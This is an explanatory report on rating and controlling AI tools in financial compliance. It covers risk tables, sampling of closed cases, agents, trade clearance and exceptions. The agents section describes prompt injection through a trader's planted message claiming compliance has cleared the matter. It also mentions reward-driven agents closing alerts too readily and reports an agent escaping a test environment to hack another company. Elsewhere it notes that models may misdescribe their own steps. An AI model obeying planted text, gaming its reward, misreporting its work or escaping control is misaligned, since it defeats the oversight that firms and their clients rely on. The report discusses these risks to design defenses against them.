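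The two approaches give different ratings to tools that decide small matters. The gift script would be rated low under an impact-led scheme, but it is medium in the table. The medium rating guards against errors that pile up unnoticed. The firm can lower it to low once it has a control against these errors, such as a price check, and has measured how well the control works.

### How a risk table can misrank tools

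Louis Anthony Cox, a specialist in risk analysis, made the best-known case against tables of this kind in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that tables combining likelihood and severity can give the same grade to risks of very different sizes, and sometimes give a higher grade to the smaller of two risks. When more harmful events are rarer, such a table can do worse than ranking risks at random.

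This can happen even with two rows and two columns. Let likelihood *p* and harm *h* each run from 0 to 1, and let the size of a risk be *p* × *h*. The table rates a risk low if both are below 0.5, medium if one is above, and high if both are. Suppose that *p* = 0.75 − *h*, so that worse events are rarer. A risk with *h* = 0.4 has *p* = 0.35 and a size of 0.14, and is rated low. A risk with *h* = 0.7 has *p* = 0.05 and a size of 0.035, but is rated medium. Under this assumption, every risk rated low is larger than every risk rated medium.

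Compliance departments come close to this pattern, because sensible firms let tools decide minor matters and only prepare material for serious ones. Suppose an uncaught mistake by the policy search does 20 times as much harm as a mistake by the gift script, and officers catch 90% of the policy search's mistakes. The policy search has the lower rating, even though each of its mistakes would then do an average harm of 0.1 × 20 = 2, compared with 1 for the gift script, whose mistakes all take effect.

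The table also leaves out volume. A tool that makes recommendations in 20,000 cases a year with a 2% error rate makes 400 mistakes, and if reviewers catch 90% of them, 40 get through. A tool that decides 300 cases a year with a 1% error rate lets three mistakes through. If the consequence is serious in both cases, the first tool gets a medium rating and the second a high one.

The objection is correct, and a firm that has the numbers should use them. With *n* cases a year, an error rate *e*, a share *c* of errors that reviewers catch and a harm *h* for each wrong outcome, the expected harm is

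*n* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *h*.

A firm could use the rating to set the minimum controls and this figure to decide which tools to work on first. In the example, it would start with the tool that lets 40 errors through. It should also raise a tool's medium rating if the expected harm exceeds that of tools it rates high.

Many firms don't have the numbers, though, because they have no formal programme for testing AI outputs. The table ranks filters high partly because the firm cannot see their errors. This is reasonable when the firm has no measurements, but measurements are a better basis for the rating once the firm can get them.

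One of Cox's conditions for designing a table is that a low cell should never share an edge with a high one, because two almost identical risks could otherwise end up two grades apart. The table here meets that condition, but it still cannot rank two tools with the same grade.

### Owners who understate a tool's authority

The manager who wants a tool usually also describes it. A higher rating means more testing and a later start, so she has an incentive to write "decision support" on the form. She may even believe it, because the procedure does say that a person decides. The surveys of AI use don't show how common this is.

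The best protection is to count missing evidence against the tool's owner. If the firm treats a tool that recommends as one that decides until its reviewers have been tested, an owner who wants a medium rating has to run the test. If the firm instead accepts the owner's description until someone disproves it, the owner does best by not measuring anything.

Someone other than the tool's owner should also assign the level. The Federal Reserve asks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts with the competence, independence and standing in the firm to bring about changes. At a large bank, a model risk team with its own access to the logs can do this. The team should also choose the cases for blind re-review, because the owner could pick easy ones.

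An advisory firm with two compliance staff has no such team, but its finance director could take ten recent cases, ask what would have happened to each if nobody had intervened, and ask the reviewer to show what she read. This would take an afternoon and wouldn't give a reliable error rate, but it would probably reveal whether reviewers rely on a summariser's output without ever opening the file.

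Independent raters may also have an incentive to rate every tool high. A risk officer gets the blame if a low-rated tool fails, but little credit if a useful tool starts on time. If she rated everything high, testing hours would again be spread evenly across all tools, which is the problem with rating by function. If each rating comes with a written reason and the log figures or test results behind it, a third person can check both the owner and the rater.

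## Controls for each rating

The inherent rating should determine which controls a tool gets. The residual rating cannot be used for this because it is calculated on the assumption that the controls work, and a firm that relaxed its controls whenever the residual rating fell would undo the improvement. The residual rating helps a firm decide whether to run the tool at all.

In the scheme below, each rating keeps the controls of the rating beneath it and adds its own.

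| Added at | Control | Failure it catches | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Inventory entry and use limits | A tool nobody has rated, or a rated tool in a job nobody approved | A search of software bills and login records finds no unlisted tool |
| Medium | Tests on the firm's own cases | A tool that did well in the vendor's tests but misapplies this firm's policies | Error rates within limits the firm set beforehand |
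| Medium | A reviewer with time, records and the power to refuse | A wrong recommendation about to become the outcome | The share of planted errors she catches |
| High | Independent validation | Tests the owner chose because the tool would pass them | Faults the validator found and the firm fixed |
| High | Logs of each decision | An outcome nobody can explain | Someone from another team can reconstruct random cases |
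| High | Samples of automatic closures | Errors that take effect unseen | An upper limit on the error rate |
| High | A way to stop the tool and reopen cases | A fault that keeps producing wrong outcomes | A timed drill |

Some tools need a substitute for the usual control. The gift script has a medium rating but no reviewer, so the firm can read a sample of its outcomes each month instead. A tool that only makes recommendations in severe matters gets a high rating but doesn't close any matters itself, so the firm should focus on testing the people who review its recommendations.

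### Low: an inventory and use limits

Under Singapore's guidelines, an inventory should record a tool's approved uses, its training data and the people accountable for it, according to The Straits Times. The Financial Stability Board's June draft adds prohibited uses and dependencies on other systems. The board found that some large banks keep this information in dedicated software, while some banks with fewer AI tools use spreadsheets. A spreadsheet is enough for a small adviser if it has a row for each use rather than each tool, since one chatbot may have three uses.

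Use limits work best when they are concrete. For the policy search, the entry could allow compliance officers to look up passages but forbid anyone to connect the search to the page where employees ask whether they may trade. Without that limit, a colleague might put the search on the intranet, and employees might treat its answers as permission. The tool would then be deciding cases while its entry still described it as preparing material.

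An inventory lists only the tools that people report, so the firm should periodically compare it with software bills and login records. If the records show six tools and the inventory has four, two tools have no rating.

### Medium: tests and a reviewer

The Financial Stability Board's draft describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to beat the simpler model already in use. In tests, the new model was not consistently better, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in practice. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. Compliance teams can also test a new tool against the existing method and allow a poor result to stop the project.

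To test the advertisement checker, the firm could run it on 300 old drafts, 30 of which had known faults. It should measure the share of faulty drafts that the tool returns rather than overall accuracy, because a checker that approved everything would be right 90% of the time. If the tool returns 27 of the 30, the true share could plausibly be from about 74% to 97%. The firm should decide what result it would accept before the test, because afterwards anyone who wants the tool will consider 27 good enough. Someone should also reread the drafts on which the tool and the old outcome disagree, since the earlier reviewer may have been wrong.

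The reviewer needs enough time to read every draft, because the tool in effect decides any draft she doesn't read. If she can properly read 40 drafts a day and marketing sends 60, the firm has to hire help or let drafts wait. A reviewer judged on drafts per hour also has a reason to agree with the tool. The firm can test whether her reading makes a difference by planting errors and checking whether she catches them.

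### High: validation, logs and a way back

A validator should choose the test cases and try to make the tool fail. For the message classifier, this could mean testing slang, Portuguese, or a conversation that makes sense only with the phone call before it. If the tool comes from a vendor, the validator may not be able to see how it works or what data went into it. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests compensating with extra testing and closer human oversight, and starting with low-risk uses. The Business Times reports that a firm in Singapore should consider limiting, suspending or replacing an outside AI service if it cannot bring the service's risk within its risk appetite.

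A validator who never finds a fault may be testing good tools or may be careless. The firm can check by giving the validator a version of a tool with a deliberate fault, such as a classifier that ignores one chat platform.

A firm needs logs to explain a decision months later. Suppose an employee asks why the trading tool refused her request in January but approved a colleague's. To answer, the firm needs the restricted list as it stood at the time, the text the model received, the model version, the rule or threshold in force, the output, and the name of anyone who acted on it. According to Debevoise, FINRA's oversight report describes similar records, including logs of prompts and outputs and a note of which model version the firm used and when.

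Running the tool again is a poor substitute for a log, because a language model can answer the same question differently and the vendor may have withdrawn the old version. The model's own explanation is also weak evidence. The Financial Stability Board's draft mentions research suggesting that a language model may describe one set of steps while using another. The log should therefore show which records the tool opened and what it changed, as well as any reasons it generated. To test the log, someone from another team can pick ten cases at random and try to explain each outcome from the log alone.

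Stopping a tool creates work. If the bank switches off the classifier that closes 700 alerts a day, and each alert takes a reviewer two minutes, the bank needs another 23 hours of reading a day, or about three more reviewers. A manager without those reviewers will hesitate to switch the classifier off. The bank could plan a partial stop, in which the classifier closes only alerts that score below 0.05 and people review the rest.

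After stopping a faulty tool, the bank has to reopen the alerts the tool closed. If a fault starts on Monday morning and nobody notices until Friday evening, the bank has 3,500 alerts to reopen, and it can identify them only if its log records the model version. Trades can't be reopened, so the firm needs a check before they go through, like the program that blocks trades in restricted companies. A drill should test how long it takes to stop the tool and whether staff can list every affected case.

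### How many closed cases to read

Nobody corrects a tool that closes cases, so the firm has to read a random sample of them, ideally without seeing the tool's reasons. Suppose the tool closes a share *p* of cases wrongly. The chance that a random closed case is correct is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* such cases are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *n* gives

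*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

For an error rate of 1%, *n* is 299. If the firm reads 299 random cases and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1% or higher, a sample of this size would contain no errors at most one time in twenty. For 0.1%, the firm needs 2,995 cases. Dividing 3 by *p* gives nearly the same numbers.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

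- The firm draws the sample at random from all of the tool's closures and fixes its size beforehand.
- The reader recognises every error.
- The sample contains no errors. With one error among 299 cases, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.
- The total number of closures is large compared with the sample. If a tool clears only 600 requests in a month, 235 are enough to support the 1% claim for that month.
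- The tool, its settings and the mix of cases stay the same, if the firm wants to apply the result to later cases.

The least realistic assumption is that the reader notices every error. If she notices only a share *c* of them, the firm should replace *p* with *c* × *p* in the formula. At *c* = 0.7, supporting the 1% claim takes 427 cases instead of 299.

A 1% limit can also be far too loose. Ten in every 1,000 of the bank's alerts involve misconduct, so if a tool closed alerts at random, about 1% of its closures would be wrong. The bank's classifier wrongly closes one in 700, or 0.14%, which is much better than chance but still leaves 250 missed cases a year. A sample of 299 closures would contain no missed cases about 65% of the time, and the bank might wrongly conclude that the tool was missing nothing. With a sample of 2,995, the chance of finding none falls to about 1.4%. Reading the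 larger sample takes 100 hours at two minutes an alert. The bank should choose *p* from the number of missed cases it is prepared to accept before it calculates the sample size.

### AI agents need limits in software

FINRA's December 2025 oversight report added AI agents as a new subject. FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval, may go beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority", and may take so many steps that people cannot easily trace or explain the outcome. It also warned that general-purpose agents may lack industry knowledge, and that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal. For example, a surveillance agent rewarded for reducing the backlog might close alerts too readily.

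These warnings are not new rules, but they affect how a firm meets its existing duties. In *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025), the law firm Snell & Wilmer interprets the report to mean that supervision and record-keeping duties change materially once a system can take action. FINRA advises firms to consider whether their agents need access restrictions, tracking of actions and defined guardrails, according to a summary by the consultancy iason.

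More detailed guidance may take a while, since Singapore's central bank does not plan to consult on AI agents until 2027 and the American guidance on models does not cover them.

A firm can start by setting limits for each kind of action. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a practitioner's checklist, sorts actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and gives each its own level of autonomy. A surveillance agent could read a trader's orders and save a note without asking, but close an alert only after a reviewer approves. Even read access needs limits, because an agent with a minor task can do serious harm if it can open sensitive client data.

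Writing "never close an alert without approval" in the agent's instructions does not guarantee that it will comply, because a language model receives its instructions as text, along with everything else it reads. In surveillance, some of that text comes from the people under suspicion. A trader could add a line to a message telling any AI system that compliance has already cleared the matter. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

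A permission enforced by software does not depend on what the model reads. If the agent's account has no right to close alerts, the case system rejects the attempt, whatever the model writes. "You can't expect the model to protect itself," Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal, a security vendor, said at a Washington conference in October, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026). He recommended placing controls outside the agent. At the same event, Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said that agents should not inherit the access rights of the employees who use them.

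In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as CNA reports.

A firm can test an agent's permissions by using the agent's account to attempt a forbidden action and checking that the system refuses. It should also check that it can see what the agent did. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey in which 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49% could audit every action.

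Permissions limit what an agent can do but do not make its notes complete, so the reviewer still has to open the records.

People disagree about how often a human should approve an agent's actions. At the Washington conference, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said that a human must always be in the loop, while Rojas doubted that agencies had the staff to be involved at every step. Suppose an agent takes 12 steps on each of 300 alerts a day. Approving every step at 20 seconds each would take 20 hours a day. If people approved only the closure of each alert, they could spend four minutes on each one in the same 20 hours. Requiring fewer approvals can therefore improve review, provided software blocks the agent from doing anything harmful in the other 11 steps.

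### How authority grows after the rating

A tool can gain authority without anyone deciding to give it more. Suppose the surveillance team has a backlog and raises the threshold for automatic closure from 0.2 to 0.3. The classifier now closes 800 alerts a day instead of 700, including two of the ten that involve misconduct. Missed cases double to 500 a year, although the team changed only one setting. The rating was already high, but the team can no longer use the earlier sample to support any claim about the error rate.

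Vendors can change a tool without the firm doing anything. A new model version may score messages differently, so the old threshold closes different alerts. The Financial Stability Board's draft reports that some international banks read vendors' release notes to spot unapproved AI features and require vendors by contract to notify them of changes. The firm can also test each new version on a fixed set of cases. A sudden jump in the share of alerts the tool closes is another sign of a change, and it may appear before the vendor's notice does.

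Sometimes only the reviewers' behaviour changes. Suppose a tool gets 2% of 20,000 cases wrong each year, which is 400 errors. If reviewers catch 90% of them, 40 get through. If reviewers get used to agreeing with the tool and catch only 60%, 160 get through. The software doesn't show this change, so the firm has to rely on records of how long reviewers spend reading each case and on regular tests with planted errors.

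A tool can also gain write access, the ability to change records in another system. Suppose an assistant drafts case notes that an officer pastes into the file. The IT department then lets the assistant save notes itself, but the same permission also lets it change a case's status from "open" to "closed". The assistant could now decide cases, perhaps without anyone in compliance knowing. The Financial Stability Board warns in its final report that agents' actions and capabilities can change "if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts", as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

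The following changes should trigger a new rating:

- a different answer to the question of what happens to a case if nobody acts
- a new threshold, instruction or rule that affects which cases the tool settles or shows to people
- a new model version, or a vendor that cannot say whether the model has changed
- a new data source, connected system or permission, especially write access
- a new purpose, client group, language or product, or a change in the rule the tool applies
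- a large rise in cases without more reviewers
- a fall in reviewers' catch rate below the level the firm relied on
- a serious error, or a sample with more errors than the firm's limit allows.

Most changes to a tool need only a short check. The rater asks whether the tool's level or the consequence of an error has changed, and whether the old test results still apply. Correcting a typing error in a prompt may take ten minutes to assess, while giving the tool write access could raise its rating from low to high.

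Some changes will escape notice, so ratings also need an expiry date. The security checklist recommends that higher levels of autonomy lapse after a set time and that people then approve each action until the accountable person renews the higher level. It also suggests triggers for a review, such as people undoing two of the AI's actions in a quarter. That threshold would suit a tool that handles a few hundred cases, but it would cause constant reviews of one that handles 50,000.

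FINRA also expects broker-dealers to update their written supervisory procedures, where necessary, as their use of technology changes, according to DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025). If a procedure still describes a tool as drafting notes when the tool can close cases, the firm needs to revise the procedure as well as the tool's rating in the inventory.

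### What heavy controls cost

Controls take staff time and delay tools that might reduce errors. Suppose staff miss 30 cases of misconduct a month without a tool and would miss 20 with it. A three-month validation then means 30 more missed cases, plus the loss of any time the tool would have saved. The delay is justified if validation has a fair chance of revealing a fault that would have let far more cases through. The Financial Stability Board also counts failure to adopt AI as a risk, because it can leave firms less able to detect fraud and cyber threats.

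Heavy controls may also push staff towards tools the firm has not approved, often called shadow AI. For example, an analyst who has waited four months for a summariser can paste an account history into a public chatbot instead. The firm then has no log or tested reviewer for that use, and client data has left its systems. The Financial Stability Board's draft advises firms to monitor, prevent and remedy shadow AI, but gives no figures on how common it is.

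The trade-off depends on how many people switch. Suppose an approved tool leads to five wrong outcomes per 1,000 cases under light controls and two under heavy ones, while an unapproved tool leads to 20. If heavy controls push a share *u* of the cases to the unapproved tool, the average per 1,000 is

2 × (1 − *u*) + 20 × *u*.

This exceeds five when *u* is above one sixth. The numbers are invented. A firm can reduce *u* by blocking public chatbots on its network, but it can't block them on employees' own phones. A firm that looks only at its approved tools would see errors fall from five to two and think the heavy controls had worked, even if total errors had risen.

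Firms can reduce the burden of the rating process by making low ratings quick to get. If an owner can register a policy search tool in a day, she has little reason to avoid the process, and validators have more time for tools that close cases. It also helps to approve a general-purpose assistant early for minor drafting and summarising, with a clear ban on using it with case files.

A firm should test a control that never catches anything before dropping it. If a reviewer has found no errors in a year, for example, the firm should plant some before moving her to other work, to check whether she still reads the files.

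## Approvals and exceptions

An approval applies a rule to a case, while an exception suspends the rule for one case. AI tools suit approvals better, because a firm handles many of them and can usually check afterwards whether the answer was right. Exceptions are rare, and reasonable people may disagree about whether to grant one. Firms receive both kinds of request when they clear employees' personal trades.

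### The rules behind a trade request

Much of trade clearance is required by advisers' own policies rather than by law. The SEC's Rule 204A-1 requires investment advisers to have a code of ethics for "access persons", broadly staff who have non-public information about clients' trades or the firm's recommendations. They must report their holdings and trades, and get approval before buying into an initial public offering or a limited offering, such as a private placement. The rule does not require approval for ordinary purchases on an exchange, so an adviser could waive its own approval requirement for a purchase of fifty supermarket shares, but not the rule's requirement for a private placement.

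FINRA Rule 3210 covers accounts that broker-dealers' staff hold at other firms, as National Law Review's *SEC Approves Consolidated FINRA Rule 3210* explains. FINRA also published Notice 26-13 on such accounts, effective 17 June 2026.

The SEC approved FINRA's Rule 3290 on 15 September 2026 to replace Rules 3270 and 3280 on outside activities, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Approves FINRA’s New “Outside Activities” Rule* (2026). The new rule covers only investment-related activities. Shaw's *SEC warns new outside activity rule isn't a free-for-all* (2026) reports that brokerages welcomed the end of their duty to monitor jobs such as bartending or driving for Uber.

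By late October, however, FINRA had not announced when the rule would take effect. Mondaq's *FINRA Rule 3290 Approved* (2026) notes that firms should keep applying the old rules until the new one takes effect. A policy tool that treats the new rule as in force could tell a broker that she doesn't have to report her bar work, although her firm still has to collect that information.

Sorting disclosures also matters under Rule 3290, because the firm's duties depend on the type of activity. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2026) describes the version FINRA submitted in May. If an outside activity involves no securities transaction, the firm assesses it and may restrict it. If it involves a securities transaction but no "selling compensation", the firm must acknowledge the employee's notice in writing. If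 the employee receives selling compensation, the firm must approve or refuse the transaction in writing, and it must supervise an approved transaction as if it were the firm's own.

Suppose an employee writes that he is "helping my brother-in-law raise money for his restaurants". A tool classifies this as an outside activity with no securities transaction. In fact the brother-in-law is selling shares and paying the employee 2% of whatever he raises, so the employee needs prior approval. The tool's label determines whether anyone has to approve the deal, even though the tool seems only to sort forms.

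### Trade clearance at each level

The ratings below reflect the serious consequence of a wrong approval.

| Level | What the tool does | Inherent rating | Control that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares | Collects the restricted list, client orders and past trades on one page | Low | A visible time on each record |
| Recommends | Proposes "approve" or "refuse" | Medium | A reviewer who catches planted errors |
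| Filters | Determines which trades need a request | High | A comparison of brokerage statements with requests |
| Decides | Approves the request and releases the order | High | A second check just before the trade |

At the lowest level, the most likely fault is outdated data. If the page shows client orders as of 9:00 and the reviewer opens it at 11:00, she will miss an order that arrived at 10:00. She can allow for this if the page shows when it loaded each record.

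The planted errors for a tool that recommends should include requests that do not match the restricted list word for word. An employee might ask to buy an option on a restricted company's shares, or shares in a subsidiary with a different name, or the restricted shares themselves through a spouse's account. A reviewer who looks only for the company's name could miss the option and the subsidiary, and the tool probably would too.

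Filtering is harder to spot in an approval process. Every request needs an answer, so a tool that approves some without human review is deciding them. Filtering happens earlier, when the tool tells an employee whether she needs to make a request. A firm's policy might exempt broad index funds. If the tool wrongly exempts a fund that holds only three supermarket chains, she makes no request and the approval system has no record of the trade.

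Crypto assets make this sorting difficult. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the January 2026 proposal for Rule 3290 would require notice and acknowledgment for personal trades in crypto assets that count as securities, but no notice for trades in bitcoin. A firm can look for wrongly exempted trades by comparing brokerage statements with employees' requests and reviewing a sample of the trades that had no request. This will not reveal tokens that an employee keeps in a private wallet.

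A tool that decides can give an answer that is correct at first but wrong by the time of the trade. For example, it might approve a purchase at 9:05, the firm might add the company to its restricted list at 11:00, and the employee might buy at 14:00. The firm can repeat the check just before execution if the order passes through its own systems, but if the order goes through another broker, the firm can only make approvals expire quickly.

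Automatic refusals can also leak information. An employee who gets a refusal may infer that the firm knows something confidential about the company she asked about, and she can try thirty company names in a few minutes. A compliance officer would notice thirty requests from one person, but a tool that handles each request separately would answer them all. The firm can limit the number of requests per person and look into employees who repeatedly leave approvals unused.

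### Robinhood's approval bots

A 2021 FINRA case involving Robinhood Financial, an app-based broker, shows what can go wrong when software approves requests with little supervision. The case concerned customers who wanted to trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price. Options can quickly become worthless, so a broker must exercise due diligence before it lets a customer trade them.

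According to FINRA, Robinhood relied on algorithms it called "option account approval bots", with only limited oversight by the firm's principals. The bots often approved customers based on "inconsistent or illogical information". A hypothetical applicant might be nineteen but claim five years of experience with options. A person who read the whole form would probably notice the contradiction, but software that checks each answer separately would not. FINRA found that Robinhood approved thousands of customers who did not meet its own criteria or whose accounts contained red flags.

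The bots appear to have been rule-based software, since FINRA calls them algorithms and does not mention machine learning. The case still matters for AI tools because the bots' approvals took effect with little human attention, and a language model used in their place would get the same high risk rating. It might have noticed that the nineteen-year-old's claimed experience was impossible, but it would make other mistakes, and those would take effect in the same way.

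Wrong approvals of this kind are also unlikely to prompt complaints until the customer loses money, because she wanted to be approved for options. Totals can give an earlier warning. In a separate complaint, the Massachusetts Securities Division alleged that about 68% of the Massachusetts customers approved for options had reported no or limited investment experience. That figure does not prove that any one approval was wrong, but a principal who saw it would have had good reason to read some of the files.

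FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution, the largest financial penalty FINRA had ever imposed. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the charges. The penalty also covered misleading statements to customers, system outages and other violations, so it does not show what the approval failures alone would have cost. FINRA linked more than $7 million of the restitution to the misleading statements and more than $5 million to the outages. Faegre Drinker's *Robinhood’s $70 Million FINRA Penalty* (2021) reports that 2,832 customers received restitution and treats reliance on technology as a main lesson of the case.

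Robinhood (2021) responded that it had introduced stricter criteria for options in September 2020. It said it had also reviewed accounts monthly since April 2020 and downgraded those that no longer qualified. A monthly review limits how long a wrong approval lasts, but a customer can lose her savings in the first week. The review will also miss contradictory answers unless it includes a check for them.

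In 2025, FINRA acted against Robinhood Financial and its sister firm Robinhood Securities for failing to establish reasonable supervisory systems. The penalty was a $26 million fine and $3.75 million in restitution, according to FX News Group's *Robinhood fined $26M (+$3.75M restitution) for AML and other violations*. The law firm Willkie (2025) says the faults included opening thousands of accounts without reasonable verification.

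The restitution concerned an automatic step called collaring, which converted certain market orders (orders to trade at the current price) into limit orders (orders with a price limit). Robinhood had not properly explained this to customers. More than 8.7 million of these orders failed or were cancelled over nearly five years, and customers lost at least $3.75 million. The average loss was about 43 cents an order, so few customers would have complained about any one order. The case was about supervision and disclosure, and collaring can work as a simple fixed rule without any AI, but the case illustrates why a tool that decides small matters gets a medium rating.

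Approval software can also become outdated when the product changes. National Law Review's *Same Exposure, Different Rules* describes how FINRA in 2026 extended its options rules, including those on opening accounts, to contracts that pay out if a company's reported revenue or another figure reaches a threshold. A firm that uses its existing approval tool for these contracts should rate the risk of that use again, because a customer's experience with ordinary options may be weak evidence that they understand the new product.

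### Why exceptions are harder to automate

A firm with 12,000 trade requests a year might receive only 30 requests for exceptions, so even a small test of a tool's recommendations would require a year's worth of them. If the tool's recommendations closely matched the compliance officer's decisions, that would not show that the decisions were right, since another officer might have decided several of them differently.

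The officer cannot find the answer in the rule, so they have to consider why the firm has it. If the thirty-day holding policy is meant to discourage short-term speculation, a sale on day twelve to pay for an operation does not conflict with that purpose.

Rule 3290 contains a similar test for exemptions from its requirements. Under the SEC notice, FINRA staff could grant an exemption "for good cause shown" after weighing everything relevant, as long as the exemption does not conflict with the rule's purpose, harm investors or go against the public interest. A firm could write a test like this into its policy, so that the officer has to explain how the exception fits the rule's purpose.

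Past waivers are flawed training data for an AI tool because they depend on who asked as well as who deserved a waiver. Suppose the sales and operations departments each have 20 employees with a good reason for a waiver and 20 with a weak one. The operations manager talks the 20 with weak reasons out of asking, while all 40 employees in sales ask. Compliance grants the 20 good requests from each department, so it approves every request from operations but only half of those from sales.

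The records show that 100% of requests from operations and 50% of those from sales were approved, although the two departments had equally good reasons. A model trained on these records may learn to favor requests from operations, especially if the forms describe the reasons only briefly. If a new operations manager forwards every request, the model will tend to recommend approving the weak ones too. Removing the department from the data may not solve the problem, because job titles and managers' names reveal the department.

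Other employees never ask because they assume the firm will refuse. Someone who borrowed money for her operation instead of requesting a waiver does not appear in the records, so a larger archive of waivers would not fill this gap.

### How a weak precedent spreads

Suppose a firm requires employees to hold their investments with brokers that send the firm electronic statements. An analyst inherits an account that a court has frozen, and compliance gives him a 90-day waiver because he cannot move it. A year later, a trader asks to extend a similar waiver because his transfer is "taking longer than expected". A busy officer agrees and cites the analyst's case. The next year, a manager gets an extension by citing the trader's case.

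A saleswoman asks to extend her waiver a second time, without giving a reason. The firm's tool searches the archive, finds "three comparable waivers, all granted", and recommends approval.

The three waivers give her request almost no support. She can move her account, which the analyst could not do. The trader's extension was a mistake, and the manager's extension copied that mistake. The search is also misleading because the archive contains only granted waivers. If officers had refused nine similar requests by email, the true record would be 3 approvals in 12 requests, but the recommendation would be the same.

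If the officer accepts the recommendation, the next search will find four waivers. Let *r* be the average number of later weak requests for which the tool relies on one bad waiver, and *c* the share of those recommendations that officers reject. Each bad waiver then leads to

*r* × (1 − *c*)

new ones on average. If this number is above 1, bad waivers multiply until the firm runs out of people to ask for them. With *r* = 3 and *c* = 0.5, it is 1.5. After four rounds the firm can expect about 13 bad waivers, including the first. If officers reject 80% of the weak recommendations, the number falls to 0.6 and the expected total is only 2.5, however many rounds follow. At *r* = 3, officers must reject more than two thirds to stop the growth. The model is simplified because a real request may rely on several earlier waivers at once.

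A firm cannot easily measure *c* for exceptions. Planting 20 false recommendations among 30 real requests a year would disrupt the work, and the officer would soon notice. Without a test, the firm should assume that the tool decides and rate it high for serious matters. The firm can lower the rating by limiting the tool to fetching records, provided the officer opens them.

There is a good argument for showing officers precedents, since a firm that ignores its past decisions may treat similar employees differently. The officer can still write down her own provisional answer before she sees them. This is too slow for routine approvals, but with 30 exceptions a year it adds little work because she has to read each file anyway. The tool can then list earlier cases, including refusals, with the reason for each decision and any precedent cited. If her answer differs from the decision in a similar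 case, she can explain the difference or change her mind.

Frequent waivers for the same reason may mean the rule is wrong. In July 2026, the SEC approved changes to FINRA's Rule 5110, which governs the terms on which brokers help companies sell securities to the public. Mondaq's *FINRA Revises Broker-Dealer Compensation Rules* reports that the changes turned three exemptions FINRA had consistently granted into general exclusions. One covers certain exchanges of debt for shares.

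Regulators can also widen an existing exception. FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval* (2026) describes a wider exception to the requirement that a principal approve how advisers' bulk orders are split among accounts. The exception will apply to all such allocations, whenever the instructions arrive. One of FINRA's reasons is that a principal's approval is of limited use in an automated environment.

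FINRA made both changes openly, by proposing new rules that the SEC then approved. A tool that copies past waivers can leave a firm with a new rule that nobody proposed. If an exceptions log shows ten extensions for slow transfers in a year, the firm should either lengthen the 90-day period for everyone or stop granting the extensions.

### Letting a tool approve but not refuse

A firm can authorize a tool to issue only approvals or only refusals. If the tool approves clear cases and passes everything else to a person, no one checks its mistaken approvals. If it instead refuses clear cases and leaves every approval to a person, the unchecked errors are mistaken refusals.

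Suppose a firm receives 1,000 trade requests in a month, of which 20 should be refused. The tool would approve 600 requests, three of them wrongly, and refuse 25, nine of them wrongly. A person would need six minutes for each request the tool leaves open.

| The tool may | Requests left for a person | Hours of review | Errors nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only | 400 | 40 | 3 wrong approvals |
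| Refuse only | 975 | 97.5 | 9 wrong refusals |
| Do both | 375 | 37.5 | 3 wrong approvals and 9 wrong refusals |

Letting a tool approve requests saves far more time than letting it refuse them, because most requests are harmless. However, it also means that nobody checks for wrong approvals, which are more serious than wrong refusals. A tool that is allowed only to approve therefore gets a high risk rating for the cases it settles. A tool that is allowed only to refuse gets a medium rating, because a wrong refusal usually has minor consequences.

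If the tool can already approve, letting it refuse as well saves only two and a half hours a month in this example and adds nine errors that nobody checks. Few firms would find that worthwhile for personal trades.

A tool that can refuse requests also makes the reviewer's work harder. After it removes 16 of the 20 bad requests, four remain among 975, or about one in 244. The research on visual search suggests that a reviewer who finds bad requests this rarely may miss a larger share of them. With an approve-only tool, 17 bad requests remain among 400, so she finds one much more often.

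A tool that approves requests needs a check before the order goes out. Employees whose requests are refused by a tool need a quick way to appeal to a person, and they need to know that no person has looked at their request. The firm should also read a sample of refusals, because appeals come mainly from people confident enough to complain, and a new employee may simply accept the refusal.

A wrong refusal can sometimes do more harm than a wrong approval, as it could for the employee who needs money for an operation. A tool that handles requests for exceptions should therefore not refuse them on its own. Refusing a customer an account can also cause serious harm, and data-protection law may restrict automatic refusals.

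Under the May version of Rule 3290, a firm that approves a paid outside securities transaction must first make a reasonable determination on four points, such as whether the deal involves one of the employee's customers, but it can refuse the transaction without assessing them. Because the firm must also supervise any transaction it approves, it may be tempted to let a tool refuse every such request.

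That would avoid wrong approvals, but it might lead some employees to stop reporting their deals. WilmerHale notes that firms must stay alert to signs of undisclosed activities, so a fall in requests after the change would be a reason to look more closely. The firm could compare the number of requests before and after the change, and have a person reconsider some of the refusals.

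## Client communications and disclosures

FINRA's Rule 2210 requires a qualified person to approve most of a broker-dealer's advertising before use. An investment adviser has more freedom with its employees' trades, because it can decide for itself who approves most of them.

### What a principal must approve

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* treats written communications differently depending on their audience. A retail communication reaches more than 25 retail investors within any 30-day period, and correspondence reaches 25 or fewer. An institutional communication goes only to institutions. Retail investors are all investors except institutions, whether or not they are customers.

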